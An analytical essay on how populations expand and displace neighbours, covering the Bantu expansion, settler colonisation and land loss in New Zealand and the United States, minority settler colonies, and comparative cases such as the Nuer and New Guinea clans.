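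Both sides gain from this trade, but the farmers have more power. The foragers depend on the farmers for iron and much of their food. Many farmers look down on the foragers, though they also respect them as hunters and healers. Custom allows farming men to marry forager women but forbids the reverse. The foragers have lost their original languages and now speak ones that came from farming peoples. Relations may have been more equal at first, when the newcomers needed the foragers' knowledge of the forest and may have asked their permission to use the land.

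In the competition equations, trade can sustain foragers by replacing some of what farmers take. In the valley where farmers can live at twenty times the density of foragers, the foragers would die out if each farmer took 5 percent of what one forager needs. If each farmer also gave back 3 percent in crops and tools, about 60 of the 100 foragers could remain. They would then depend on the farmers for much of their living, as the rainforest foragers do.

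Coupé and colleagues simulated how exchange with foragers affects farmers. Farming groups enter a map of savannah and forest from the north-west. They can split into new groups, and they move when food runs short. They can harvest 78 to 99.5 percent less in forest than in savannah, depending on the run. When a farming group comes close to a forager group, the two form a link. The foragers then supply the farmers with food, and each group tries to stay near the other when it moves.

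About one in ten attempts to cross the forest succeeded. Farmers who cared most about staying near their forager partners made about six times as many attempts as those who considered only the food available, so more of them got across. Exchange with foragers helped farmers live in this difficult habitat, but when the foragers supplied more food, the crossing took longer, because farmers who had enough to eat had less reason to move on.

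This result doesn't show that trade kept the foragers alive, because Coupé and colleagues held the number of foragers nearly constant and let food pass only from foragers to farmers. The evidence that foragers benefited from trade comes from living communities, and how long they have traded this way is uncertain.

The Kwadi speakers of Angola's Namib Desert lost their language. Some of their descendants, the Kwepe, now speak Kuvale, the Bantu language of the cattle herders who dominate the area. The Kwadi speakers were also herders, so this was not a case of farmers displacing foragers. Their language belonged to a family that probably arrived with herders from East Africa about 2,000 years ago. *Genome-wide variation in the Angolan Namib Desert reveals unique pre-Bantu ancestry* (Oliveira, Fehn and colleagues, 2023) reports finding two women who still remembered many Kwadi words and much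 of the grammar.

Oliveira and colleagues analysed DNA from 208 people in nine groups in and around the desert. The Kwepe and three other low-status groups had about 10 to 14 percent southern African forager ancestry and 4 to 5 percent East African ancestry, and the rest was mainly related to Bantu speakers. They mixed with Bantu speakers an estimated 600 to 1,100 years ago, but people spoke Kwadi until the mid-twentieth century. The language thus seems to have lasted for centuries after Bantu speakers began to marry into the community. The forager ancestry doesn't match any known forager population, ancient or living, so it probably came from a people who no longer exist as a separate group.

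### One advance or several

A family tree of living languages can make the Bantu expansion look like one continuous advance, even if some of the early settlers died out. In 2021, Seidensticker and colleagues used radiocarbon dates to argue that the population of the Congo rainforest had collapsed and that new groups of Bantu speakers later resettled the forest. They found a sharp drop in human activity between about AD 400 and 600, which began in southern Cameroon and Gabon and appeared slightly later in parts of the inner Congo Basin.

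As in Europe, fewer dates could reflect less activity rather than fewer people, and archaeologists have excavated little in much of Central Africa. But if the collapse was real, some of today's languages arrived with the later settlers, and the early sites that linguists use to date their trees might belong to people whose languages have no living descendants.

Fortes-Lima and colleagues found some genetic support for repeated waves of migration. Across 38 populations with both genetic and linguistic data, geographic distance had a correlation of 0.65 with linguistic differences and 0.17 with genetic differences. The correlation between genetic and linguistic differences was only 0.01, which is no better than chance. A closer match would be likely if one series of migrations had spread both the genes and the languages, but mixing between speakers of distantly related Bantu languages could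 also have weakened the connection.

Wang and colleagues think the men from Xaro belonged to a community of settlers that a later wave of Bantu speakers displaced. No living population in the samples has the same mixture of ancestries, and most people in the region now have less forager and herder ancestry than the men did. However, an unsampled population could be descended from these earlier settlers. In South Africa, by contrast, people who lived up to about 700 years ago were genetically similar to the Bantu speakers who live there now.

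Bantu speakers did not bring iron and cereal farming with them as a single package. Coupé and colleagues describe a scenario in which the earliest migrants had neither farming nor metal. *Phylogeographic analysis of the Bantu language expansion supports a rainforest route* favours an account in which they grew root crops, cleared land with stone axes, hunted and fished. Pearl millet needs a dry season, and conditions in the forest became more suitable for it about 2,500 years ago. Iron also came well after the first migrations.

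When Bantu speakers reached East Africa, they gave up much of their earlier farming and adopted local crops, including sorghum and finger millet. They even replaced their word for pearl millet with a local one. Some of their words for ironworking seem to come from other languages, so they may have learned the craft from their new neighbours. Bantu speakers had therefore spread a long way before they had all the advantages that writers often credit for their success, and they got some of these from the peoples they met.

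Some historians distrust the word "expansion" for reasons like these. Jan Vansina put "the Bantu expansion" in quotation marks in the title of a 1995 article. The word suggests one people pushing outward with a common purpose, but the migrants seem to have moved in small communities, for local reasons, and often among speakers of other languages. Coupé and colleagues, who cite Vansina, write that the old picture of a wave sweeping away everyone in its path has given way to a more fragmented one, with retreats as well as advances.

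Defenders of the word reply that large numbers of people did migrate. The steady loss of diversity and the very high share of West African ancestry in Mozambique would be hard to explain if local people had mostly stayed where they were and changed their language. Later waves don't undermine this argument, since those settlers were also Bantu speakers whose ancestors came from the same homeland. *Phylogeographic analysis of the Bantu language expansion supports a rainforest route* adds that archaeologists have found little sign of earlier foragers in much of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so there may have been few people there to take up a new language.

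This is convincing evidence of migration, but weaker evidence that fast population growth drove the spread. Fortes-Lima and colleagues found signs of growth within the past 10 to 30 generations, or roughly 300 to 900 years, long after Bantu speakers reached southern Africa. Their method covers only the past 50 generations, so it would have missed any growth during the first migrations. If the rainforest did lose most of its people after AD 400, the later settlers may have moved into largely empty land, as some newcomers perhaps did in Britain and the Paris Basin. They could then have taken over the forest without having larger families than its earlier inhabitants.

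## Written records of settler colonies: censuses, disease, treaties and land seizure

European settlers left censuses, laws, treaties and title deeds. Historians can often use these to date a change in population or landholding to the year and to find out why a people lost its land, which they can seldom do from bones and genomes. But the settlers kept nearly all of these records, and they counted themselves much more carefully than the people they displaced.

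### Population counts and their defects

| Country | Year | Newcomers and their descendants | Indigenous people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1800 | 5.3 million | about 600,000 |
| | 1900 | 76 million | 237,000 |
| Australia | 1788 | about 1,000 | 300,000 to over 1 million |
| | 1901 | 3.8 million | about 95,000 |
| New Zealand | 1840 | 1,500 to 2,000 | 70,000 to 90,000 |
| | 1858 | about 59,000 | about 56,000 |
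| | 1896 | about 700,000 | about 42,000 |

The American figure for newcomers in 1800 includes almost 900,000 enslaved people, who were not settlers by choice. The Native American figure for that year is an estimate by the demographer Russell Thornton, since the census did not attempt a full count of Native Americans until 1890. The Constitution left "Indians not taxed" out of the count used to divide seats in Congress among the states. Australia's figure of 95,000 is a later reconstruction, because its 1901 constitution excluded Aboriginal people from official population totals until 1967.

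Population estimates for the time before contact are much less certain. In 1930 the anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown put Australia's original population at about 300,000. In the 1980s the economic historian Noel Butlin argued for a million or more, because he thought smallpox had killed many people before any colonist could count them.

In *Taupori Māori*, Pool and Kukutai prefer Captain Cook's figure of about 100,000 Māori in New Zealand in 1769, while Brian Wearing cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000. Pool and Kukutai argue that Māori arrived too recently, around 1250 to 1300, to have reached a much higher number. This argument is more convincing against a population of a million than against one of 200,000, because growing by an extra 0.14 percentage points a year for nearly 500 years is enough to double the final population.

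Later counts of Māori have problems too. The census of 1858 missed some people, and even in the 1890s officials did not record Māori births and deaths, as the New Zealand Gazette's *Population and Migration Statistics* acknowledged. Sources give either 39,854 or 42,113 Māori for 1896, probably because they treated people of mixed descent differently. *'Improving' the Māori* (Riddell, 2000) notes that the census listed 5,762 "half-castes" according to whether they lived as Māori or as Pākehā (New Zealanders of European descent).

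None of these defects could reverse the trend. Between 1840 and 1896, the number of settlers in New Zealand rose several hundredfold and the Māori population fell by roughly half.

### Births and immigration in New Zealand

In the 1860s and 1870s, New Zealand's population grew mainly through immigration. Between 1861 and 1880, net immigration was about 251,000 and births exceeded deaths by 141,000, according to Te Ara, the country's official online encyclopaedia. Immigration therefore accounted for 64 percent of the growth. Te Ara's *Critical period* attributes most of this immigration to the gold rushes of the 1860s and the government's assisted passages in the 1870s.

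Over the next 20 years immigration supplied 12 percent of the growth, or 34,000 people, compared with 248,000 from natural increase. It is unclear from the table whether these figures include Māori. If they do, the settlers' own natural increase was somewhat larger, because Māori deaths exceeded births for most of the period. The pattern was similar in 1897, when the colony gained 12,142 people through natural increase and 2,752 through migration, according to official figures that exclude Māori.

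This division understates the effect of immigration, because most immigrants were young adults who soon had families, and their children count as natural increase. *Contribution of Immigration to Population Growth*, in *An Encyclopaedia of New Zealand* (1966), lists the non-Māori population by birthplace. In 1861, 72 percent had been born overseas, and people born in New Zealand became the majority only in 1886.

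If immigration had stopped in 1840 and the settler population of 1,500 had then grown by 4 percent a year, it would have reached about 16,000 by 1900, far below the Māori population at its lowest. It was actually about 770,000. Pool and Kukutai describe 4 percent as close to the maximum growth rate for a population without immigration.

Large families alone therefore could not have displaced Māori. The settlers belonged to a much larger society from the start. In 1841 Britain and Ireland had about 27 million people, more than 300 for every Māori, and the ships and money to send some of them overseas.

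The early United States is a better example of growth through births. Its population grew by about 3 percent a year between 1790 and 1860, doubling about every 23 years. In the 1820s it grew by 3.2 million, while officials recorded only about 140,000 immigrants. White women had an average of about seven children around 1800.

In colonial America, high birth rates were partly a result of taking land. Benjamin Franklin argued in 1751 that colonists married young because land was cheap and a couple could easily get a farm. If he was right, part of the colonists' growth advantage came from displacing other people, and they would have lost that part if Native nations had been able to keep settlers out.

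### How many people disease killed

The diseases settlers brought killed many indigenous people, but estimates of how many depend on the size of the population beforehand. In the early twentieth century, the ethnologist James Mooney added up figures for individual tribes and estimated that about 1.15 million people had lived in North America north of Mexico. Epidemics had probably already reached many of the tribes his sources described, so his figure is likely too low. Thornton's estimate is about 7 million.

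In 1966 the anthropologist Henry Dobyns estimated the Native population before European contact at 9.8 to 12.25 million by multiplying the lowest recorded population by 20 or 25. He later raised his estimate to 18 million. Multiplying by 20 assumes that the population fell by 95 percent, so the result cannot be used to show that it did. In New Zealand, multiplying the 1896 Māori population of 42,000 by 20 would give 840,000 for 1769, more than eight times Cook's figure. The historian David Henige criticised high estimates of this kind at length in *Numbers from Nowhere* (1998).

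Scholars also disagree about how far disease acted alone. *Beyond Germs* (2015), edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, argues that war, slavery and forced movement made epidemics deadlier and slowed recovery from them. A healthy population with enough food can regain its numbers within a few generations of an epidemic, but people who have lost their fields or been crowded into camps by soldiers are much less likely to.

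Evidence from New Zealand partly supports this argument. According to Te Ara's *Māori population change*, Māori numbers probably kept growing for a time after 1769 and fell only when measles, influenza and tuberculosis became more common in the early nineteenth century. Pool and Kukutai think the losses would have been worse if more Māori had lived close together or near the ports. Māori had also adopted pigs and potatoes, and the better diet gave them some protection against infection.

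Between half and four-fifths of the decline from 100,000 to 42,000 happened after 1840, once large-scale settlement had begun. However, numbers fell steeply in the 1850s, before the government confiscated any land, so disease was probably still an important cause.

### War, lost land and fewer births

Many Māori also died in wars with each other. Between about 1810 and 1840, tribes that had obtained European muskets attacked rivals who had few or none. *Māori and European population numbers, 1838–1901*, on the government history website NZHistory, calls these Musket Wars a major factor in the population decline. Pool and Kukutai, however, consider them less important than disease. They estimate that 4,000 Māori died each year from all causes in this period, and that war directly or indirectly caused perhaps 700 of those deaths.

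That is about one death in six. Many of the others would have happened anyway, since a stable population of 100,000 with a life expectancy of 30 years, Pool and Kukutai's estimate for 1769, would have about 3,300 deaths a year. On these rough figures, war could account for most of the deaths above that normal level, so NZHistory's view seems at least as reasonable.

Settlers killed many indigenous people directly, although the records are incomplete because killers often had reason to hide the killings. In *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley counts about 9,500 to 16,000 Native Californians killed between 1846 and 1873. Over roughly the same period, California's Native population fell from about 150,000 to 30,000. These killings account for 8 to 13 percent of the decline, while hunger, disease, forced labour and flight account for much of the rest. In Australia, a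 project led by the historian Lyndall Ryan has identified more than 10,000 Aboriginal victims of frontier massacres, counting only attacks that killed six or more people.

Loss of land killed people more slowly. Pool and Kukutai report that in every region of New Zealand where Māori lost land, child mortality then rose markedly and took several decades to fall. In the 1880s a newborn Māori girl could expect to live just over 20 years, less than before Europeans arrived, while a newborn Pākehā girl could expect more than 55. Two-fifths of the Māori girls born in the 1890s died before their first birthday.

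Māori also had fewer births. New infections caused miscarriages, sexually transmitted diseases made some women infertile, and poor nutrition made it harder to conceive. In the late nineteenth century, settlers had a higher rate of natural increase than Māori, but colonisation had caused much of the difference, so it would be misleading to describe this as a contest between a culture that wanted to grow and one that didn't.

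### Two explanations of settler growth

In *Ecological Imperialism* (1986), the historian Alfred Crosby argued that Europeans did best in temperate places such as New Zealand because the animals, plants and germs they brought with them could thrive there too. Cattle and sheep multiplied on the grasslands, European weeds covered the disturbed ground, and European germs killed many of the people who might have resisted. Settlers could then live much as they had in Europe. On Crosby's account, much of their success came from biological processes that no settler had planned.

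James Belich's *Replenishing the Earth* (2009) put more weight on migration booms. Belich argued that English-speaking settlement became explosive in the nineteenth century, when some regions at least doubled their population in a decade. Money and migrants poured in, and much of the work was building towns, roads and farms for the next arrivals. When a boom collapsed, the survivors recovered by exporting food and raw materials to Britain or the older American cities. Belich thought Indigenous peoples had often been able to cope with gradual European settlement, but not with these booms.

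New Zealand's timing fits Belich better. By 1840, Māori had lived with European germs, crops and animals for decades, and they still outnumbered settlers by about 40 to one. The non-Māori population grew from 95,000 in 1861 to 254,000 in 1871, a rate well above Belich's threshold. By 1881 it had nearly doubled again, to 487,000.

But the two accounts are compatible. Immigrants could not have fed themselves and paid for imports so easily if wheat and sheep had done badly in New Zealand. Crosby explains why Europeans could live there in large numbers, and Belich explains why they arrived when they did. Neither account depends on the settlers having had an unusual desire for children.

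### How Māori lost their land

In 1840 Māori chiefs and representatives of the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi (te Tiriti o Waitangi in Māori). Its English text gave the Crown sovereignty and promised Māori undisturbed possession of their lands. It also gave the Crown pre-emption, the sole right to buy land that Māori wanted to sell. Boast, in *Te tango whenua*, thinks Britain included pre-emption mainly because it was standard colonial practice, and partly to protect Māori from private buyers.

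Pre-emption also made the government the only legal buyer, so it could buy land cheaply, sell it to settlers for more, and use the profit to bring in more immigrants. By 1865 it had bought about two-thirds of the country, often promising reserves that turned out to be small or inaccessible. Maori had lost nearly 99 percent of the South Island by then, according to NZHistory's *Maori land loss, 1860-2000*.

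Much of New Zealand's land left Māori ownership before settlers were a majority. About 65 percent had done so by 1860, when the Māori and settler populations were roughly equal. Most of that land was in the South Island, where few Māori lived, so the share of Māori who had lost their homes was smaller.

In the North Island, many tribes organised to stop the sales. In 1858 they made Pōtatau Te Wherowhero their king, and some chiefs placed their land under his authority so that nobody could sell it. The government saw this movement, the Kīngitanga, as a challenge to the Queen and an obstacle to buying land. In July 1863 it ordered Māori near Auckland either to swear allegiance and surrender their weapons or to forfeit their land, and British troops invaded Waikato, the centre of the movement. Māori held out for months, but by April 1864 the larger British force had driven them south.

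Parliament, which had no Māori members, passed the New Zealand Settlements Act 1863 in December of that year. Confiscation under the act worked in several steps:

1. The governor and his council decided that a tribe, or "any considerable number" of its members, had rebelled since 1 January 1863.
2. They declared the area where the tribe held land to be a district under the act.
3. They chose sites there for settlements and took the land they wanted, which ended every existing claim to it, including the claims of people who had not rebelled.
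4. Owners could apply for compensation, but only if they had not fought, helped the rebels or refused to give up their weapons. Those living in the colony had six months to apply in writing.
5. The government gave farms to soldiers who had enlisted in return for land, then sold the rest. It could use the proceeds to pay for the war and for further colonisation.

According to the act's preamble, the best way to secure peace was "the introduction of a sufficient number of settlers able to protect themselves". The New Zealand Gazette's *Legislation Review Despatch* describes a plan for about 20,000 settlers, including some 4,000 men from the colony's own force. Others would come from Europe at the colony's expense. The government wanted the confiscation to increase the population, and it planned to use the new settlers to hold the land.

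The *Suppression of Rebellion Act 1863*, passed on the same day, prevented courts from questioning actions taken against the rebellion under the governor's orders. According to NZHistory, courts martial could sentence people to death without appeal.

The government confiscated about 1.2 million acres in Waikato and later returned about a quarter, but generally not to those who had fought for the Kīngitanga. Tribes that had stayed neutral or supported the government also lost land, while Ngāti Maniapoto kept territory that the Kīngitanga still controlled. Keeping land therefore depended partly on being able to defend it.

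Māori then lost much of their remaining land by peaceful means. Laws of 1862 and 1865 ended the Crown's monopoly on buying Māori land and set up the Native Land Court, which converted customary ownership into titles that the owners could sell. Until 1873 the court named no more than ten owners for each block. These owners may have been meant to act as trustees for their relatives, but they legally owned the land, and some sold it to pay their debts. Surveys could cost a fifth or a quarter of a block's value, and families also had to pay for food and lodging during long hearings.

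From 1873 the court listed every owner, which gave government agents another way to acquire land. They bought individual shares, asked the court to divide the block and took the Crown's portion. They could then repeat the process on the remaining land. In 1909 Parliament required owners to decide on sales at public meetings, but in 1913 the government exempted itself. By 1920 Māori owned only about 8 percent of the country, according to Tupu.nz's *Mā te whenua e whanake ai te whānau*.

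### The Cherokee: treaty, removal and allotment

In the Treaty of Holston in 1791, the United States guaranteed the Cherokee the land they had not given up. By the late 1820s, the Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper in their own language. Georgia nevertheless claimed their territory, declared Cherokee laws void and later distributed Cherokee land to its own citizens by lottery.

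The Indian Removal Act of 1830 allowed the president to offer eastern tribes land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own. Each exchange formally required the tribe's agreement. The House of Representatives passed the Act narrowly, by 102 votes to 97. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia continued to apply them and President Andrew Jackson did not stop it.

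In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a removal treaty without the authority of their government. Thousands of others petitioned against it, but the Senate ratified it. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the remaining Cherokee and held them in camps before the journey west. A common estimate is that 4,000 of about 16,000 people died. Most of them died of disease, so disease and removal can be hard to separate as causes of death.

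The same treaty promised that no state or territory would ever include the Cherokee's new land without their consent. But in 1887 the Dawes Act began to divide reservations into private farms, with 160 acres for each head of a family, and to open "surplus" land to settlers. Congress at first exempted the Cherokee, then extended the policy to them in the 1890s. Their territory became part of the new state of Oklahoma in 1907. Across the United States, Native-owned land fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy.

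### Growth under the settlers' rules

If settlers had simply outgrown their neighbours under common rules, they would have bought land from willing sellers at negotiated prices and left everyone else alone. Some of this did happen. Māori chiefs often invited settlers for trade, and some sold land knowing what a sale meant. Māori custom had also allowed conquest, as the Musket Wars show, so settlers did not introduce land seizure to New Zealand.

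But in both countries the settlers' governments could change the rules when the existing ones limited them. New Zealand's government banned competing buyers when it wanted cheap land, confiscated land when owners stopped selling, and replaced collective ownership with titles that were easier to buy. The United States broke its guarantees to the Cherokee in the east and later in Oklahoma. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress could override Indian treaties without the tribes' consent.

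Population growth still mattered a great deal. It supplied soldiers and voters, and it created demand for land that politicians wanted to satisfy. Where few settlers came, Māori kept more of their position. In 1921 Māori still outnumbered Pākehā in the Hokianga district, where poor soils or bad roads had discouraged settlement. In Auckland there was less than one Māori for every 100 Pākehā.

Even some officials doubted that confiscation served the colony. William Martin, a former chief justice, warned in 1863 that the same policy had failed to bring peace to Ireland. Donald McLean, the minister responsible for Māori affairs, concluded in 1869 that confiscation had been an expensive mistake. In the *Waikato Raupatu Claims Settlement Act 1995*, the Crown acknowledged that it had invaded Waikato in breach of the treaty and had wrongly called its people rebels.

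### Wolfe's thesis and its critics

Patrick Wolfe called settler colonial invasion "a structure not an event", meaning that colonisation continues after the fighting stops. He argued that settlers need the land permanently, so their institutions continue to dissolve the native society that has a claim to it. *Decolonizing Settler Colonialism* (Veracini, 2017) describes an early version of Wolfe's phrase, from 1998, as one of the founding statements of the field. Wolfe also proposed the term "structural genocide" for what killing, removal and assimilation have in common.

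In New Zealand, the land court took Māori land without violence after the war, and the government was still taking land under public works laws in the 1960s. One official account of the Native Lands Acts stated the hope that individual ownership would make Māori society more like the settlers' own. The Dawes Act in the United States had a similar purpose.

Kauanui accepts much of this but criticises scholars who cite Wolfe without engaging with Indigenous peoples themselves. Their work can leave the impression that only settlers act, which becomes another form of elimination. Such an account would miss the Kīngitanga, for example, which slowed land sales, fought a war and still exists.

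The historian Robin Kelley raised a different objection in 2017. Wolfe contrasted settlers who wanted land with colonisers who wanted labour, but settlers in southern Africa took land and also relied on African workers, whom they had no interest in eliminating.

The thesis is also hard to test. If killing, assimilation and legal recognition can all be ways of eliminating a native society, it is unclear what a settler government could do that would count against the thesis. New Zealand's government took Māori land for decades, but from 1929 it lent money to develop Māori farms, and its welfare and health programmes later helped the Māori population grow. Wolfe's thesis is useful for describing how land loss continued under different laws, but it does not explain as well why the loss slowed.

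### Ancient parallels

In *The Ancient Roots of Settler Colonialism*, Pelgrom argues that the elimination of native societies is much older than the modern capitalism, nationalism or Enlightenment thought that many scholars connect it with. He distinguishes "settler colonization", in which migrants without an empire behind them replace a population, from "settler colonialism", in which a state supports the migrants with law, ideology and soldiers, and he thinks both existed in antiquity.

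He begins with Machiavelli's theory that conquerors who want power are satisfied when the local people submit, but migrants driven by hunger or crowding need the land itself and so drive its inhabitants out. Machiavelli added that migrants too few to do this cooperate with the locals until they become strong enough. New Zealand's early settlers, outnumbered 40 to one, seem to fit this pattern.

Cyrene, a Greek colony founded in Libya in 631 BC, began as a small settlement that depended on the goodwill of local powers, according to the historian Herodotus. When later waves of migrants from Greece wanted farms, the colony seized land and killed or displaced local people. Pelgrom finds that such seizures often coincided with demands for equality among Greeks; giving poor citizens land abroad let rich citizens keep their estates.

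Ancient historians described similar campaigns by Rome. Livy reported that Rome almost exterminated the Aequi, an Italian people who had attacked Roman colonists, and that the common people of Rome welcomed the execution of prisoners. Polybius wrote that Gauls went to war when a popular Roman politician proposed dividing their former territory among citizens, because they believed Rome now intended to destroy them.

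These stories may be exaggerated, since ancient writers often inflated conquests to glorify the victors. Archaeologists have found little sign of the massacres that later texts describe at Greek colonies from before the sixth century BC. Most of these colonies had only a few hundred settlers, who seem to have lived alongside the local people. Later colonies were larger, but Pelgrom acknowledges that nobody has good figures for how many native people survived them. The texts are better evidence that Greeks and Romans could imagine replacing a people, and sometimes approved of it, than of how often they did it.

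If Pelgrom is right about the causes, inequality at home could drive expansion as strongly as population growth does. A society with a stable population might still send settlers abroad if it promised land to every citizen and would not redistribute the land it already had.

### Settlers who remained a minority

France invaded Algeria in 1830 and used many of the methods that Britain used in New Zealand. After a large revolt in 1871, it confiscated several hundred thousand hectares, and an 1873 law made it easier to divide collectively owned land and sell it to Europeans. War, famine and epidemics had already reduced the Muslim population from perhaps 3 million in 1830 to about 2.1 million in 1872.

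But that population recovered and reached about 8.5 million in 1954, when Algeria also had about a million Europeans. A war for independence began that year. The country became independent in 1962, and most of the Europeans left within months.

Several differences from New Zealand help to explain the outcome. France had about 11 people for every Algerian in 1830, while Britain and Ireland had 300 or more for every Māori. French families had fewer children than British ones, and relatively few French people wanted to emigrate, so many of Algeria's settlers came from Spain, Italy and Malta. Algerians had also lived for centuries with the same livestock and grains as Europeans, and with most of the same diseases, so the advantages Crosby describes hardly applied.

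Settlers were far fewer in Kenya, where the 1962 census counted about 56,000 Europeans among 8.6 million people. The colonial government had reserved much of the best farmland in the highlands for them, and from 1915 it offered 999-year leases. After an uprising in the 1950s, Kenya gained independence from Britain in 1963. The new government bought many of the settlers' farms with British loans and divided them among African families.

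The settlers in both colonies had an industrial homeland, modern weapons and laws written in their favour, but they lost power within about 130 years in Algeria and 70 in Kenya. These advantages were evidently not enough without a large share of the population. International opinion had also turned against colonial rule by then, so a settler minority might have lasted longer in an earlier century. White South Africans, a larger minority with their own independent state, held power until 1994.

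### Recovery without the land

The Māori population began to rise around 1900, although many settlers in the late nineteenth century had expected Māori to die out. It grew as immunity to the new diseases improved and Māori doctors such as Māui Pōmare and Peter Buck led public health campaigns. In the 1950s, while Pākehā were having a baby boom, natural increase among Māori exceeded 4 percent a year. In the 2023 census, 887,493 people identified as Māori, about 18 percent of the country, up from roughly 5 percent in 1896, according to maorilanguage.info's *FAQ about Māori Population*.

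Native American numbers have also recovered. The 2020 census counted 9.7 million people who gave American Indian or Alaska Native as a race, including 3.7 million who gave no other. The total had been 5.2 million in 2010. Births alone could not produce growth of 6 percent a year, so much of the increase must reflect changes in the census questions and in how people described themselves. Some of the earlier decline may also have come from people of mixed ancestry calling themselves white because they found it safer.

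Māori landholdings have recovered much less than the Māori population. In the 1995 settlement, Waikato received land and money worth $170 million, as NZHistory reports, but by then the Crown held only a small part of what it had confiscated. For several decades the Māori population grew faster than the Pākehā population, but Māori regained little land because the settlers' descendants held titles that the courts enforced.

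The difference in birth rates did not last either. Between 1972 and 1978 the average number of children per Māori woman fell from 5.1 to 2.8, mainly because many women started taking the contraceptive pill. By the 1980s it was almost the same as for Pākehā women.

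## Neighbouring peoples with similar technology and different growth

Farmers and settlers had crops, tools and germs that their neighbours lacked, so it is hard to tell how much any expansionist norms contributed to their expansion. A cleaner comparison would be between neighbouring peoples who lived in much the same way on the same kind of land and differed mainly in customs that affect growth.

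The famous cases are also weak evidence because historians picked them for their outcome. Suppose 100 fast-growing societies each lived next to a slower-growing one, and ten of them displaced their neighbours. In a list of only those ten cases, the faster-growing society would win every time, even though the other 90 displaced nobody. Peoples who kept their land, such as the foragers of the Rhine-Meuse wetlands, seldom appear in lists of great expansions. To find out how often fast growth leads to displacement, researchers need to choose cases without regard to whether displacement occurred.

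### The Nuer and the Dinka

The Nuer and the Dinka of what is now South Sudan come close to the first kind of comparison. In the nineteenth century both herded cattle on the same flood plains, grew sorghum, fished, fought with spears and spoke closely related languages. Yet according to the anthropologist Raymond Kelly's *Nuer Conquest*, the Nuer expanded eastwards and quadrupled their territory between about 1820 and 1890, mostly by taking land from the Dinka.

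Kelly traced the expansion to bridewealth, the cattle that a groom's family gives to the bride's family. Nuer custom required more cattle for a marriage than Dinka custom did, so Nuer families tried to keep larger herds than they needed for food. Larger herds need more dry-season pasture, which survives mainly near rivers and marshes. Raids on the Dinka supplied both cattle and pasture. Nuer families then used the captured cattle for more marriages, which kept both the payments and the demand for cattle high.

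If Kelly is right, the Nuer's expansionist culture came from a norm about weddings. The norm could have this effect without anyone valuing conquest or large families, and an outsider who knew of it in 1800 might not have predicted the expansion.

Other scholars have put more weight on how the Nuer organised for war. In 1961 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that Nuer descent groups often feuded with each other but joined forces against outsiders, so a quarrel on the frontier could bring in more warriors than the nearby Dinka could raise. This is compatible with Kelly's account, since bridewealth could explain why the Nuer wanted pasture and organisation could explain how they took it. Organisation is also partly cultural, though it has little to do with growth.

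A third explanation is environmental. Much of the Nuer homeland flooded every year, and unusually high floods may have pushed herders out in search of drier ground. If so, the Nuer may have moved because of where they lived, which complicates the comparison with the Dinka. Nobody counted cattle or recorded marriage payments in the region in 1820, so scholars have to infer these from later records. This makes it difficult to separate the effects of bridewealth from those of floods.

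Many Dinka became Nuer. Johnson (2009), in *Tribal Boundaries and Border Wars*, examined relations between the two peoples along the Sobat and Zaraf rivers and rejected the usual picture of constant hostility. They fought while the Nuer were taking the land, but afterwards the Nuer assimilated individual Dinka through adoption of captives and marriage. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who studied the Nuer in the 1930s, thought that people of Dinka descent made up at least half of most Nuer tribes.

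Absorption on that scale could explain much of the Nuer's growth. If their population grew fourfold in seventy years, as their territory did, it grew by about 2 percent a year, which would be very fast for a herding people without modern medicine. But if half of the population by the end was descended from the Dinka whose land the Nuer had taken, the descendants of the original Nuer would only have doubled, growing by about 1 percent a year.

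The Nuer expansion is good evidence that a difference in customs can lead one people to displace another without better technology. We can't infer much from it about how often this happens, since anthropologists study it because it succeeded. Many other cattle-keeping peoples make large marriage payments, and a single case can't show how many of them expanded.

### Group extinction in New Guinea

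A better sample for that purpose comes from New Guinea, where anthropologists described many small farming societies that had fought each other with similar weapons until recently. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, used these descriptions to test a theory about how customs spread. If groups with a useful custom survive and groups without it disappear, the custom will become more common even if nobody copies it. How fast this happens depends on how often groups disappear, so the team counted the groups in each area and how many had gone extinct over a known period.

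Five areas had usable figures, and their rates of group extinction ranged from about 8 to 31 percent per 25-year generation. Among the Mae Enga, for example, five of 14 clans disappeared in 50 years, or about 18 percent a generation. The 31 percent figure is the least reliable because it comes from a single extinction in ten years, in an area that had between eight and 24 groups. With 24 groups, the rate would be only about 10 percent.

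Even if 10 or 20 percent of groups disappeared in each generation, a region's customs would change slowly. Suppose a tenth of the groups have a custom that protects them completely, 10 percent of the others disappear in each generation, and the surviving groups split to fill the empty land. The ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each generation, so the custom takes about 42 generations, or a little over 1,000 years, to spread from 10 percent of groups to 90 percent. If 20 percent disappear in each generation, it takes about 500 years. Soltis and colleagues likewise concluded that this process could not explain changes that happen in much less than 500 to 1,000 years.

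Even this pace is close to the fastest possible, because the calculation assumes that every extinction happens to a group without the custom. In practice, a group can also lose its land because of a bad harvest, a failed alliance or an enemy ambush. Such extinctions remove groups with the custom as well as groups without it, so the custom spreads more slowly. However, groups can also copy a successful neighbour, which may spread the custom much faster than extinction does.

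In these figures, a group counted as "extinct" once it had lost its land and no longer acted as a group. Most of its members usually survived and took refuge with relatives by marriage or with allies, and their children grew up as members of the host group. Displacement happened mostly through flight and then absorption, after fighting that killed a minority.

The survey is a better guide than a list of famous conquests because it includes groups that survived as well as those that disappeared. But it covers about 14 extinctions, and they are not a random sample, since some of the anthropologists recorded detailed clan histories because they were studying warfare. The survey also measures how often groups lost their land, not whether the winners had been growing faster. An extinction counts the same whether the winning clan had more sons or better allies.

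### Growth without conquest

The Nuer and the clans of New Guinea had no state to protect anyone's land. Even when communities share a government that enforces property rights, one can outgrow its neighbours by having more children and keeping them in the community. The Amish of North America and Israel's Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews) are the best-known current examples.

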